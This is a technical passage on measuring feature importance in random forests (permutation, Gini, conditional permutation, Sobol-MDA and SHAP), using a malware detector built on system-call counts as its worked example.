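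Breiman and Cutler proposed using z to test whether the importance is above zero, but Strobl and Zeileis (2008) showed in *Danger* that this test doesn't work. Growing four times as many trees doubles z, although the data provide no more evidence. In their simulations, one of the five columns, a flag, was informative, and they varied its strength, the number of rows (100 to 500) and the number of trees (100 to 500). More trees made the test more likely to detect the flag. More rows made it less likely, and with many rows and few trees the test never detected the flag. As it should, the raw score increased with the flag's strength and the number of rows, and didn't depend on the number of trees. They therefore rejected any claim of significance based on z. In randomForest, the option scale = FALSE returns the raw score.

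Another way to give the scores a scale is to add a noise column. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) divides every score by that of a random column. On unseen rows, though, a random column's expected score is zero, so the ratios could be huge or negative by chance. It would be safer to add several noise columns and compare the real scores with the highest noise score.

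scikit-learn's example lists a column only if its mean loss exceeds twice the standard deviation over the shuffles. This guards against an unlucky shuffle, but the standard deviation doesn't include the uncertainty from having these particular test rows or this particular forest. To estimate that, one would have to resample the test rows and retrain the forest on new samples.

### How the metric changes the ranking

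When 97% of the programs are malware, shuffling a system call that helps the forest recognise benign programs can hardly lower accuracy. If shuffling a call made Merilehto's forest flag as malware all of the roughly 2,160 held-out benign programs it had recognised, accuracy would fall by only 0.026.

Shuffling one hypothetical system call makes the forest flag 1,080 more benign programs as malicious, half of those it had classified correctly, while shuffling another makes it miss 1,080 more of the roughly 81,000 malicious programs.

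| Metric | Loss from 1,080 more false alarms | Loss from 1,080 more missed malware |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| F1, benign as the positive class | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| F1, malware as the positive class | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Average of the two classes' recall | 0.21 | 0.007 |

By accuracy the two calls are equally important. By average recall, the first is about 30 times as important as the second.

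*An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) explains why permutation importance based on accuracy works poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. A forest trained on such data predicts the rare class only for rows with a specific pattern. Shuffling an informative column easily destroys this pattern in rows of the rare class but seldom creates it in rows of the common class. Most of the changes in prediction therefore occur in the rare class, which has little weight in the error rate.

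One version of permutation importance replaces the error rate with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a random malware run gets a higher malware probability than a random benign run, with ties counting half. This measure gives both classes equal weight. In a fully grown tree every leaf is pure, so the tree's AUC is the average of the two classes' recall.

Janitza and colleagues tested this on simulated tables with 15 informative columns and 50 noise columns. With 500 rows, 1% of them in the rare class, the accuracy-based scores ranked informative columns no better than chance, while the AUC-based scores did somewhat better. With 1,000 rows, neither type of score got much worse until the rare class fell below 10%. They also found that imbalance matters less for columns with strong effects. Merilehto's test set has thousands of benign programs, so accuracy-based scores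 would probably still separate the strongest calls from noise, but they could rank those calls in a misleading order.

Another weakness of accuracy and F1 is that they depend only on the forest's verdicts. For two classes, scikit-learn's forest labels a run malware if its average malware probability exceeds 0.5. If shuffling a call lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.55 for every malicious run, no verdict changes and the call's importance is zero, although the forest has become much less certain. AUC falls only if some malicious runs now rank below benign ones, such as a false alarm at 0.60.

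Log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forest gave to the true class, always registers the change. For these malicious runs it rises from 0.05 to 0.60. But log loss is infinite if every tree is wrong about a run, so software has to set a minimum probability. It also counts every run equally, so malware dominates the average unless one weights the classes.

| Metric | Weight of benign programs when 3% of runs are benign | Changes in probability that alter no verdict |
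|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3% | Hidden |
| F1, benign as the positive class | High | Hidden |
| AUC | Equal to malware | Visible if they change the order of the runs |
| Log loss | 3% | Visible |

AUC and per-class log loss would be sensible metrics for a detector like Merilehto's. scikit-learn can compute several metrics from the same predictions on the shuffled data, so using both takes little extra computation.

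### Gains in out-of-bag probability

Verdicts also lose information when one uses a forest to choose columns. Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, proposes a criterion based on probabilities instead. It involves no shuffling. The procedure starts with no columns and adds one at a time, growing a small forest for every candidate. Let S be the columns chosen so far, and let p(i, S) be the probability that a forest trained on S gives to the true class of row i, using only trees for which the row is out-of-bag. A candidate column f scores

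Gain(f) = (1/N) Σ max(0, p(i, S + f) − p(i, S))

where the sum runs over the N rows. Rows whose probability rises count in full, and rows whose probability falls count as zero.

Ignoring the falls is reasonable because most of them are noise. Oh's forests have 40 trees, so each probability comes from about 15 out-of-bag trees, and a typical candidate affects most rows only by chance. If that chance variation is normal with variance σ², setting the falls to zero reduces the variance from each of these rows to 0.34σ². It also adds about 0.40σ to the average, but this addition is similar for all candidates, so it has little effect on the ranking.

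Oh compared several criteria within the same procedure on 26 public data sets. Stability measures how similar the chosen columns are when the training data change, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more similar than by chance:

| Criterion | AUC of classifiers using the chosen columns | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, falls set to zero | 0.8692 | 0.514 |
| Gain, falls included | 0.8655 | 0.449 |
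| Log loss | 0.8682 | 0.417 |
| Accuracy | 0.8504 | 0.265 |

Accuracy did worst on both measures. Many candidates have exactly the same accuracy, so noise decides between them.

The benchmark also compares the two standard importance scores. Classifiers had nearly the same AUC whether they were trained on the top columns by impurity-based importance (0.8620) or by permutation importance (0.8619). But the impurity-based selection of columns was much more stable (0.853 against 0.518), and in a timing test on one processor core it took 23 seconds in total, against 701 for permutation. The stability result supports an earlier finding, cited by Nembrini and colleagues, that impurity-based rankings can be more robust to changes in the data. However, stability is not evidence that a ranking is correct, because a bias towards columns with many values would recur in every sample.

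Oh's criterion is poorly suited to a table in which 97% of the runs are malware. A call that raised the true-class probability by 0.01 for every malware run and lowered it by 0.30 for every benign run would still get a positive score. In Oh's simulations with 20 common-class rows for every rare-class row, the criterion found more of the informative columns than log loss did, but classifiers using the columns chosen by log loss recognised the rare class better. Oh suggests giving the rare class more weight but hasn't tested this.

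### Two rankings of one Android malware forest

Kulkarni and Stamp (2024), in *XAI and Android Malware Models*, computed both Gini and permutation importance for the same random forest. They used KronoDroid, a data set of Android apps with 289 columns based on system calls and 200 static ones, such as the permissions an app requests. They trained the forest to identify a malware sample's family, not to separate malware from benign apps, using the 31,046 samples from the ten largest families. The forest had 100 trees, scikit-learn's default settings otherwise, and 468 input columns. It classified 93.2% of the test samples correctly, the best result of the six models they tried.

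By the forest's built-in Gini importance, the top three columns were ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION (permission to see the phone's approximate location), total_perm (the number of permissions) and the system call read. None of them was among the top 20 by permutation importance. Only four of the top ten by Gini importance were. Permissions dominated the permutation ranking, but five system calls appeared in its lower half:

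| Permutation rank | Column | Type | Mean loss | Spread over shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SEND_SMS | Permission | 0.0033 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED | Permission | 0.0032 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | TimesSubmitted | Other | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 13 | mprotect | System call | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |
| 15 | sysinfo | System call | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 17 | fsync | System call | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 18 | prctl | System call | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
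| 20 | fchmod | System call | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

The spread is larger than the mean for all five system calls, so their scores could easily be zero. This is not true of any of the ten permissions in the top 20. The difference fits the expectation that columns with many values have more variable scores, since system calls are counts and permissions are flags.

Cardinality could also explain why read ranks third by Gini importance but so low by permutation importance. It can't explain why ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION ranks first by Gini importance, because that feature is a binary flag.

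The losses are hard to interpret. Kulkarni and Stamp give mean squared error as the performance measure, which makes little sense for malware families because their code numbers are arbitrary, and they don't say whether they shuffled training or test rows. If the figures are losses of accuracy on the test samples, shuffling even SEND_SMS causes only about 20 more misclassifications among some 6,200 samples.

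Such small losses in an accurate forest suggest that many columns carry the same information, so the forest can do without any one of them. In another experiment, they removed the least useful columns step by step, and the forest needed only about ten of the 468 to reach its full accuracy, which supports this explanation.

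## Calls that occur together

Shuffling any single column barely affected Kulkarni and Stamp's Android forest, probably because other columns carried the same information. System calls overlap like this very often because programs make them in fixed combinations. Methods for scoring importance divide it very differently among overlapping calls, and some assign none to any of them.

### Why calls come in groups

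Programs access files, processes and registry keys (entries in Windows' central database of settings) through handles, which they open, use and close. A program that locks a file normally unlocks it later, and one that opens a registry key normally closes it, so the counts in each pair are nearly equal in most runs. Windows closes most kinds of handle with the same system call, NtClose, so its count rises with the counts of the calls that open handles. Malware techniques also produce groups of calls that occur together. To inject code into another process, a program typically opens the process, allocates memory in it, writes to that memory and starts a thread there.

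*A Benchmark API Call Dataset for Windows PE Malware Classification* (2019) lists the most strongly correlated pairs of API calls for several types of malware, including adware and downloaders. The correlations range from 0.99 to 1. If two counts have a correlation of exactly 1, either can be calculated from the other, so using both gives a forest no more information than using one.

### A forest with identical columns

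Suppose that half the runs are malware and that two flags, A and B, are set in every malware run and in no benign run. Each tree then needs only one split, on either flag. If 60 trees in a forest of 100 split on A and 40 on B, the Gini importance of A is 0.60 and that of B is 0.40, because every split removes all the impurity. The difference is due to chance. If each tree picked a flag by tossing a coin, about one forest in 18 would be at least this uneven. Scoring the splits on out-of-bag rows wouldn't remove the difference, because the splits separate the classes just as well on those rows.

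Shuffling A gives half the runs the wrong value of A. In those runs, 60 trees vote for the wrong class and outvote the other 40, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 and the permutation importance of A is 0.5. Shuffling B produces at most 40 wrong votes in any run, too few to change the majority, so the permutation importance of B is 0.

With a third identical flag, the forest might use the three flags in 34, 33 and 33 trees. Shuffling any one of them then leaves at least 66 correct votes, so all three permutation scores are zero, although the forest uses no other columns. Deleting every column with a score of zero would therefore remove all the columns the detector uses.

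| Score | Two flags (60 and 40 trees) | Three flags (34, 33 and 33 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Permutation, forest's accuracy | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Permutation, accuracy tree by tree | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.170, 0.165, 0.165 |
| Permutation, forest's log loss | 0.46, 0.26 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 |

Tree-by-tree accuracy and log loss both register wrong votes that don't change the verdict.

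Gini scores sum to 1, so they can't all be zero, but calls that occur together split the credit. Five identical calls that share half the total get about 0.10 each and rank below a lone call with 0.15. However, the random draw of columns at each split favors the group. Merilehto's forest draws seven of 59 columns, so at least one of five copies would be available at 48% of splits, against 12% for a lone call. Each copy can therefore rank too low while the group's total is too high.

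### Importance borrowed from other columns

A column with no effect of its own can even rank first. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome that was the sum of two columns plus noise. Three more columns had no effect, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with both effective columns, which had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the three columns with no effect had the highest impurity-based importance.

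A useless column can gain importance because it reflects both effective ones. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for each effective column, so it often offers the better first split. NtClose could gain importance in this way because its count reflects every activity that involves handles.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found a similar effect on permutation importance. They simulated a linear outcome from twelve columns. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent. The fourth column had a coefficient of zero, but its covariance with the outcome was 10.8 because the three columns correlated with it had coefficients of 5, 5 and 2. The fifth column had a coefficient of −5 and a covariance of only −5. Trees therefore often split first on the fourth column, and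 permutation importance greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated columns. The effect was strongest when few candidate columns were available at each split.

Correlation raises a column's permutation score when trees use that column in place of the columns correlated with it, and lowers the score when those columns still provide its information after it is shuffled. According to *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013), the score also depends on the number of columns in the correlated group, and a more informative column in the group doesn't necessarily rank above a less informative one.

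### Runs that no program would produce

Shuffling one flag in the two-flag example makes A and B differ in half the runs, though they never differ in the original data. Shuffling Merilehto's counts would create stranger rows, in which a run could exceed his limit of 2,500 calls or unlock files hundreds of times without ever locking one.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that permutation importance is misleading when features are correlated, because shuffling one of them forces the model to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data. In the paper's example, a medical model includes sex and pregnancy as features, and shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

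If two columns are always both large or both small in the training data, every tree in a forest still has a leaf that covers a large value in one and a small value in the other. The tree extrapolates that leaf's estimate from rows in which both values are large or both are small, depending on where it happened to split. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 rows in which two columns had a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome depended on only one of them. The predictions depended almost entirely on that column where there were data, but elsewhere they also depended on the other column, which therefore gained importance.

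They also simulated an outcome from ten columns of data with 2,000 rows. Five columns had the same coefficient, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a column with a coefficient 20% larger. Linear models, which extrapolate correctly here because the true relationship is linear, ranked all five about equally.

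One defence of ordinary shuffling is that it correctly describes the forest as a mathematical function. If A and B disagree, the 60/40 forest does follow A. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, say that importance scores from a random forest apply only to the fitted forest, not the process that generated the data. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls it "not outright wrong" for a column to score highly when it is merely correlated with an influential one, because there are different concepts of importance.

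How the forest responds to odd rows also matters in practice, because an attacker can make one kind of call without the calls that usually accompany it. But this defence applies only to questions about the forest. No real run in the example shows whether A or B better indicates malware when they disagree, so the scores of 0.5 and 0 are not evidence that A distinguishes malware better than B does.

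### Shuffling among similar runs

Conditional permutation shuffles a column only among runs that have similar values in the correlated columns. The method of Strobl and colleagues goes through these steps for each tree:

1. Select the columns whose correlation with the column of interest is above a limit, such as 0.2.
2. Find the thresholds that the tree uses on those columns, and use them to divide all the runs into cells.
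3. Shuffle the column of interest among the out-of-bag runs within each cell, and measure the loss of accuracy.

The average loss over the trees estimates how much the column adds to the forest's accuracy when the forest already has the columns correlated with it. In the simulation with twelve columns, the two strongest correlated columns now scored about the same as the two strongest independent ones. Correlated columns with little or no effect still scored too high, but by much less. The changes were modest in data on 310 short protein chains with 104 measured properties. One property rose from 11th to 7th place, and two that had ranked above it fell below it.

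The equal scores in the simulation suggest that the conditioning was incomplete. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model, a fully conditional score is proportional to the variance a column has left once the others are known. The correlated columns have 13% of their variance left, so under full conditioning the strong ones should have scored far below their independent counterparts. Debeer and Strobl describe a continuum from marginal importance, which ignores the other columns, to partial importance, which counts only what a column adds to them. Conditional permutation falls between the two because the cells in a tree are coarse.

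*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports less encouraging results from other simulations. Conditional scores favoured the strong independent columns when the trees could choose among three or eight columns at each split. The conditional scores also varied widely, and neither they nor the ordinary scores matched the model that generated the data.

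Debeer and Strobl traced some of the instability to the R package party, which conditions on any column whose association with the column of interest has a p-value below 0.8. Even with a limit of 0.5, half of all unrelated columns would pass, so the number of conditioning columns changes at random from one data set to the next. The p-value for a given correlation also shrinks as the data set grows. With Merilehto's 250,533 rows, a correlation of 0.01 would have a p-value below one in a million, and the method would condition on nearly every call. Debeer and Strobl's package, permimp, selects conditioning columns separately for each tree and uses a limit of 0.05. It gave steadier scores and was more than ten times as fast on the protein data, but it is still somewhat sensitive to the number of rows.

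Neither package would detect that the flags in the two-flag forest are copies. A tree that splits on A gains nothing by also splitting on B, so it contains no threshold on B that could be used to form cells. The software would shuffle A among all the runs and return 0.30 and 0.20, the same values as without conditioning.

### Shuffling and removing groups

One can also shuffle a whole group of columns in the same order, so that each run gets its lock and unlock counts from the same other run. This estimates how much the forest relies on the group, and gives 0.5 for both the two flags and the three. The groups can be based on knowledge of the operating system (all registry calls, for example) or on the correlations. The method doesn't rank the calls within a group, and it still creates unrealistic rows if the group is related to calls outside it.

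The permutation scores of a group's members don't determine the group's importance. For two columns with equal variances and equal coefficients in a linear model, the joint importance is (1 + ρ) times the sum of the separate scores, where ρ is the correlation between the columns. If ρ = 0.9, the joint importance is 1.9 times the sum.

Removing a column and retraining the forest avoids unrealistic rows. The loss of accuracy estimates how much worse the detector would be if it no longer logged that call. The loss is zero for each of two identical flags, because the new forest uses the other one. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of columns and then retraining as the most reliable check for such substitutes. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low after they shuffled its column and retrained the forest, presumably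 because other columns carried much of the same information.

The drawback is that Merilehto would have to train 59 extra forests for single calls and 1,711 for all pairs. Random differences between forests could also hide small losses unless he trained several forests for each comparison. A low score only justifies removing one call at a time. After each removal, he would have to recompute the scores of the remaining calls, because the removed call may have been the substitute for one of them.

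### Ignoring a column without retraining

In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) developed a less computationally intensive way to estimate the loss from removing a column. MDA, or mean decrease accuracy, is another name for permutation importance. They proved that, for numerical outcomes, ordinary permutation importance converges to a sum of up to three terms, depending on the software. One is the explained variance that would be lost without the column. Another is a similar quantity calculated as if the column were independent of the others. The third has no clear interpretation and grows with the dependence between columns.

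Only the first term measures what a detector would lose. Divided by the variance of the outcome Y, it is the total Sobol index:

ST(j) = (Var(m) − Var(m₋ⱼ)) / Var(Y)

Here m is the best possible prediction from all the columns, and m₋ⱼ is the best possible prediction without column j.

Their Sobol-MDA estimates this index from the existing forest. At every split on column j, it sends each row down both branches, so a row ends up in several leaves. The new prediction for an out-of-bag row is the average outcome of the training rows that reach the same set of leaves. Sobol-MDA is the resulting rise in the forest's squared error, divided by the variance of the outcome.

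Bénard and colleagues tested it on 1,000 rows with 200 columns in five independent groups of 40. Columns in the same group had correlations of 0.8, and one column in each group affected the outcome. The probability that these five columns were the top five was as follows:

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sobol-MDA | 0.90 |
| Permutation, out-of-bag error of the forest | 0.33 |
| Permutation, tree by tree | 0 |
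| Removing each column and retraining | 0 |

The retraining method did badly because it split the data several times, which made its estimates noisy. The splitting would matter much less with 250,533 rows.

In another simulation, each column in a pair with a correlation of 0.9 had a true index of 0.07, and each column in a pair with a correlation of 0.6 had a true index of 0.10. Sobol-MDA gave 0.05 and 0.08, which ranks the pairs correctly. Tree-by-tree permutation importance gave 0.24 and about 0.10, which reverses the ranking.

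The proof that Sobol-MDA converges to the right value assumes continuous columns without exact copies, so it doesn't cover call counts. In the two-flag forest, Sobol-MDA would be 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B instead of zero, because a tree that splits only on A predicts no better than guessing once A is ignored.

Two calls that carry the same information both have a low total Sobol index, even when it is estimated perfectly. This is useful for choosing a few columns that predict well but, as Bénard and colleagues point out, not for finding every influential column.

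### Separating a call from its partners

Fröhlich and colleagues change how the trees choose their splits. At each split, their local sample weighting gives every row a separate weight for each candidate column:

weight = P(value) / P(value | the other columns)

A row gets a large weight if its value in the candidate column is unusual given its other values. In the weighted data, the candidate column is roughly independent of the others, so a useless column loses the association with the label that it had only through correlated columns. The resulting importance estimates the column's effect in a hypothetical population where it varies independently of the others.

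They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every effective column ranks above every useless one. In the hardest of their linear simulations, two effective columns were both strongly correlated with the same useless column. With 5,000 rows and 100 columns, each with three possible values, an ordinary forest scored 0.417 and the weighted forest 0.999. A forest scores 0.417 if it ranks that useless column first and the two effective ones next, so the ordinary forest probably made this mistake almost every time.

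Both forests scored 0.417 with only 500 rows, and the weighted forest scored 0.656 with continuous columns and 5,000 rows. In all these settings, the weighted forest predicted ordinary test data about as accurately as before.

Very large weights would make each split depend on a few rows, so the user sets a minimum effective sample size. A lower minimum separates the columns better but can make predictions less accurate. All the forest simulations had numerical outcomes, so it is unclear how well the method works for classifying malware. The method also can't separate calls that always occur together, because there are no runs with only one of them that it could weight more heavily.

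In June 2026, Zhou, Xu and colleagues proposed a simpler correction in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*. For each column, they drop all the columns correlated with it, then train one forest with the column and one without it, and report the difference in accuracy. This estimates how useful a call would be if the calls correlated with it were unavailable, so two identical calls should both get full credit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method slightly overestimates importance, because dropping the correlated columns also removes information that the column itself doesn't contain.

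The evidence for this correction is weak. On public heart disease data, for example, age and sex scored near zero in an ordinary forest and much higher after the correction. Zhou and colleagues consider this an improvement because both are medically important, but that doesn't establish how high either should score on this data.

The method also measures correlation within each class, so it can miss calls that overlap. If malware makes two calls more often than benign programs do, but the calls are unrelated within each class, the method keeps both. For calls A and B, the correlation is undefined because neither flag varies within a class.

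The remedies give these scores for the two-flag forest:

| Method | A | B | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation, ideal | 0 | 0 | What the flag adds when the other is known |
| Conditional permutation, in party or permimp | 0.30 | 0.20 | The same, but it misses the copy |
| Shuffling both together | 0.50 for the pair | 0.50 for the pair | The forest's reliance on the pair |
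| Removing one and retraining | 0 | 0 | The loss from no longer logging the flag |
| Sobol-MDA | 0.36 | 0.16 | The same loss, as a share of variance |
| Dropping the partner first | 0.50 | 0.50 | The flag's value without its partner, if the method recognises the pair |

### Equally accurate forests with different rankings

When two calls are interchangeable, nothing in the data favours one over the other. If the two-flag forest were trained again with a different random seed, 55 trees might use B. The new forest would be just as accurate, but B would rank first. A's permutation score would fall from 0.5 to 0, and B's would rise from 0 to 0.5.

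Strobl and colleagues advise growing enough trees that the results don't differ systematically between seeds. In this example, more trees bring the two Gini scores closer to 0.50, but which flag ranks first still depends on the seed. The permutation scores also remain unstable, because a one-tree majority is enough to give one flag all the importance.

Larger sets of columns can also be interchangeable. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes the statistician Bradley Efron's study of prostate cancer, in which different combinations of genes could predict the disease, so even useful genes could have low importance scores. Kulkarni and Stamp's forest could work with about ten columns, and a different ten might have worked as well.

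The number of columns drawn at each split also affects how often a tree splits on one call because a correlated call wasn't drawn, so two forests with the same F1 can rank correlated calls differently. Strobl and colleagues suggest trying several values. Debeer and Strobl recommend the value that gives the most accurate forest, arguing that the scores describe only that forest. Using the most accurate forest makes sense for explaining one detector, but trying several values is better for finding out whether a conclusion about malware depends on this setting.

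One can measure stability over seeds by training perhaps 20 forests on the same rows and comparing their rankings. Training each forest on a different random 80% of the runs, drawn without replacement, also includes the uncertainty from the data. Drawing with replacement would duplicate runs, and some copies would be in-bag and others out-of-bag for the same tree. Leaving out whole malware families is a stricter test.

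A simple comparison is the number of calls that two top-ten lists share. With 59 calls, two random lists share 1.7 on average, so the overlap needs a correction for chance. If each list has k of n calls and they share r, then

stability = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

This score is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. Two top-ten lists with seven calls in common score 0.64. The average over all pairs of forests measures the stability of the list, and the range of ranks for each call shows which positions are uncertain. Comparing the forests' accuracy on held-out data is also useful, since forests that perform equally well may still rank the calls differently.

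Low stability may only mean that each forest used a different call from the same group. One can check this by adding up the Gini scores within each group and ranking the groups instead of the calls. The total for A and B is 1 with every seed, no matter how the trees divide the splits between them. Permutation scores can't be added up this way, so one has to shuffle all the calls in a group together.

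## Explaining the verdict on a single program

A local explanation shows why a detector flagged one particular program by scoring the columns for a single run. An overall ranking of the columns can't show this, even if it stays the same with every seed. Two common ways to get a local explanation from a random forest are to follow the run's path through each tree and to compute Shapley values, which come from game theory.

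### What the average leaves out

In the ten-run tree that starts with W, D has 32% of the Gini importance, but only the five runs with W = 1 reach the test on D. The tree classifies the other five, M5 and B2 to B5, without testing D, so D's score does not help explain those verdicts.

Gini importance also has no sign, so an analyst who finds a high-ranked call in a flagged program's trace could mistake it for evidence of malice when it counted in the program's favour.

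### Following the path

Ando Saabas, who wrote the Python library treeinterpreter, proposed explaining a verdict by the changes in malware share along the run's path, the same contributions that MDI-oob uses. For the benign run B1:

1. At the root, half the runs are malware, so the probability starts at 0.5.
2. B1 has W = 1. In that group the malware share is 0.8, so W gets +0.3.
3. B1 has D = 1, which puts it in a leaf with no malware. The probability falls from 0.8 to 0, so D gets −0.8.

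R scores zero because B1 never reaches the test on R. The scores add up to the verdict: 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. Writing into another process's memory made B1 look like malware, but its low number of sleeps outweighed that. In a forest, each column's score is the average of its scores across the trees.

The scores depend on the order of the splits. In the ten-run tree that starts with D, B1 goes straight from 0.5 to 0, so D gets −0.5 and W gets nothing, although both trees classify all ten runs identically.

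*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that a column's score can fall when the model relies on it more. In its example, a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The tree tests fever first, and for a patient with both symptoms, cough gets a score of +40. A second tree makes the same predictions, plus 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough matters more in this tree, so the tree tests it first, and cough's score for the same patient drops to +25.

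Averaging over trees reduces this problem, as it does for Gini importance. For B1, the average over the two ten-run trees is +0.15 for W and −0.65 for D. But forests pick the best available split, so some orders are much more common than others.

### Shapley values for B1

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains of a joint venture among the people who took part. For a detector, the columns are the players and the gain is the change in malware probability. One reveals the run's values one column at a time, notes how much each changes the expected probability, and averages over all possible orders. With p columns, the score of column j is

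φ(j) = Σ |S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p! · (v(S + j) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S of other columns, and v(S) is the expected probability when only the columns in S are known.

The method needs a rule for columns that are still unknown. In the path-dependent version, the calculation follows the run's branch at a split on a known column. At a split on an unknown column, it takes both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. If only D is known for B1, half the weight goes to the W = 1 branch, where D = 1 leads to a probability of 0. The other half goes to the W = 0 branch, where R is unknown and the malware share is 0.2. The expected probability is therefore 0.1. These are the values for all the sets:

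| Known columns | Expected malware probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| W | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 |
| R | 0.4 |
| W and D | 0 |
| W and R | 0.8 |
| D and R | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

With three columns there are six orders:

| Order of revealing | W | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, D, R | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| W, R, D | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| D, W, R | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| D, R, W | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| R, W, D | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
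| R, D, W | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.60 | −0.05 |

The first row matches the path method, which uses only the order in which the tree tests the columns. R gets −0.05 although it isn't on B1's path, because as long as W is unknown, B1 might belong on the other branch, where six file reads would indicate a benign program.

Like the path scores, Shapley values add up to the difference between the run's probability and the starting value, which is −0.5 here. A column's Shapley value also never falls when the model changes so that the column contributes more to the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* shows that Shapley values are the only additive method based on the same expected values that has both properties and gives missing columns a score of zero. In the paper's small user study, 34 people divided the extra risk in the first tree between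 fever and cough. The most common choice was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values.

### TreeSHAP and its two versions

Merilehto's detector uses 59 columns, which have about 6 × 10¹⁷ subsets, too many to evaluate separately. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm computes the same values in one pass through each tree. As it moves down the tree, it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf. The time per tree is proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 columns took 0.08 seconds.

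The background-data version fills in unknown columns with values from other runs. If only W is known for B1, it combines W = 1 with the D and R of each of the ten runs. Nine of the ten have D above 1.5, so the expected probability is 0.9. The path-dependent version gives 0.8 because it uses only the five runs that reached the split on D.

A third option, the conditional version, averages over only those runs that match all the known values. In the ten-run table, D = 1 already identifies B1, and so does R = 6, so revealing either brings the probability to 0. The four methods give B1 these scores:

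| Method | W | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | +0.30 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Shapley, path-dependent | +0.15 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Shapley, background data | +0.20 | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| Shapley, conditional | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

All four rank D first among the reasons for the benign verdict, though the conditional version ties it with R. The conditional version is also hard to estimate from real call counts, because few runs have the same values in even a handful of columns.

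The path-dependent version needs no background data, but it is unclear what it measures. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that it estimates neither of the other two versions, even with very large data sets. The paper also presents two trees that compute the same function but for which the path-dependent version ranks different columns first on some rows. The background-data version gives both trees the same scores because it depends only on their predictions. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that when columns are correlated, path-dependent scores can differ from background-data scores even with unlimited data. Because call counts are strongly correlated, the background-data version is the safer choice for a malware detector. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for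 Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used packages are based on the background-data version.

Its drawback is the amount of computation, which grows with the number of runs explained times the number of background runs. Explaining all of Merilehto's held-out runs against his whole training set would involve about 21 billion pairs of runs. Liu and colleagues note that the usual software bases its estimates on at most 100 background rows. A random sample of 100 of Merilehto's training runs would contain about three benign programs, and about one such sample in 20 would contain none. Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, FastPD, processes the two sets of runs separately, so its computation grows with the sum of their sizes. But it also grows exponentially with tree depth, so FastPD may not be practical for fully grown trees.

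The scores also depend on the choice of background runs. With a random sample, an alert's scores explain the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, which is about 0.97 in Merilehto's data. If a program's malware probability is 1, the difference to divide among 59 calls is only 0.03. A background of benign programs would be more useful to an analyst, because the scores would then explain how the flagged program differs from benign ones.

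### From local scores to a ranking

Gini importance is an average of local scores. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) defines a local version that follows a run's path through the tree and credits each column with the falls in impurity at its splits. For B1, impurity goes from 0.50 to 0.32 to 0, so W gets 0.18 and D gets 0.32. W gets 0.18 in all ten runs, while D gets 0.32 in five and R gets 0.32 in the other five. The averages are therefore 0.18 for W and 0.16 each for D and R, which equal the unscaled Gini scores. The same holds for a forest if one averages over each tree's training rows.

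These local scores measure certainty and don't show whether a split moved the program toward malware or benign. W gets a positive score for B1 although it moved the probability the wrong way, because a group with 80% malware is purer than one with 50%. A score can also be negative when a split brings the program closer to the right verdict. If a split in Merilehto's forest moved a benign program from the root, where 97% of runs are malware, to an evenly mixed group, impurity would rise from 0.06 to 0.50 and the column would get −0.44.

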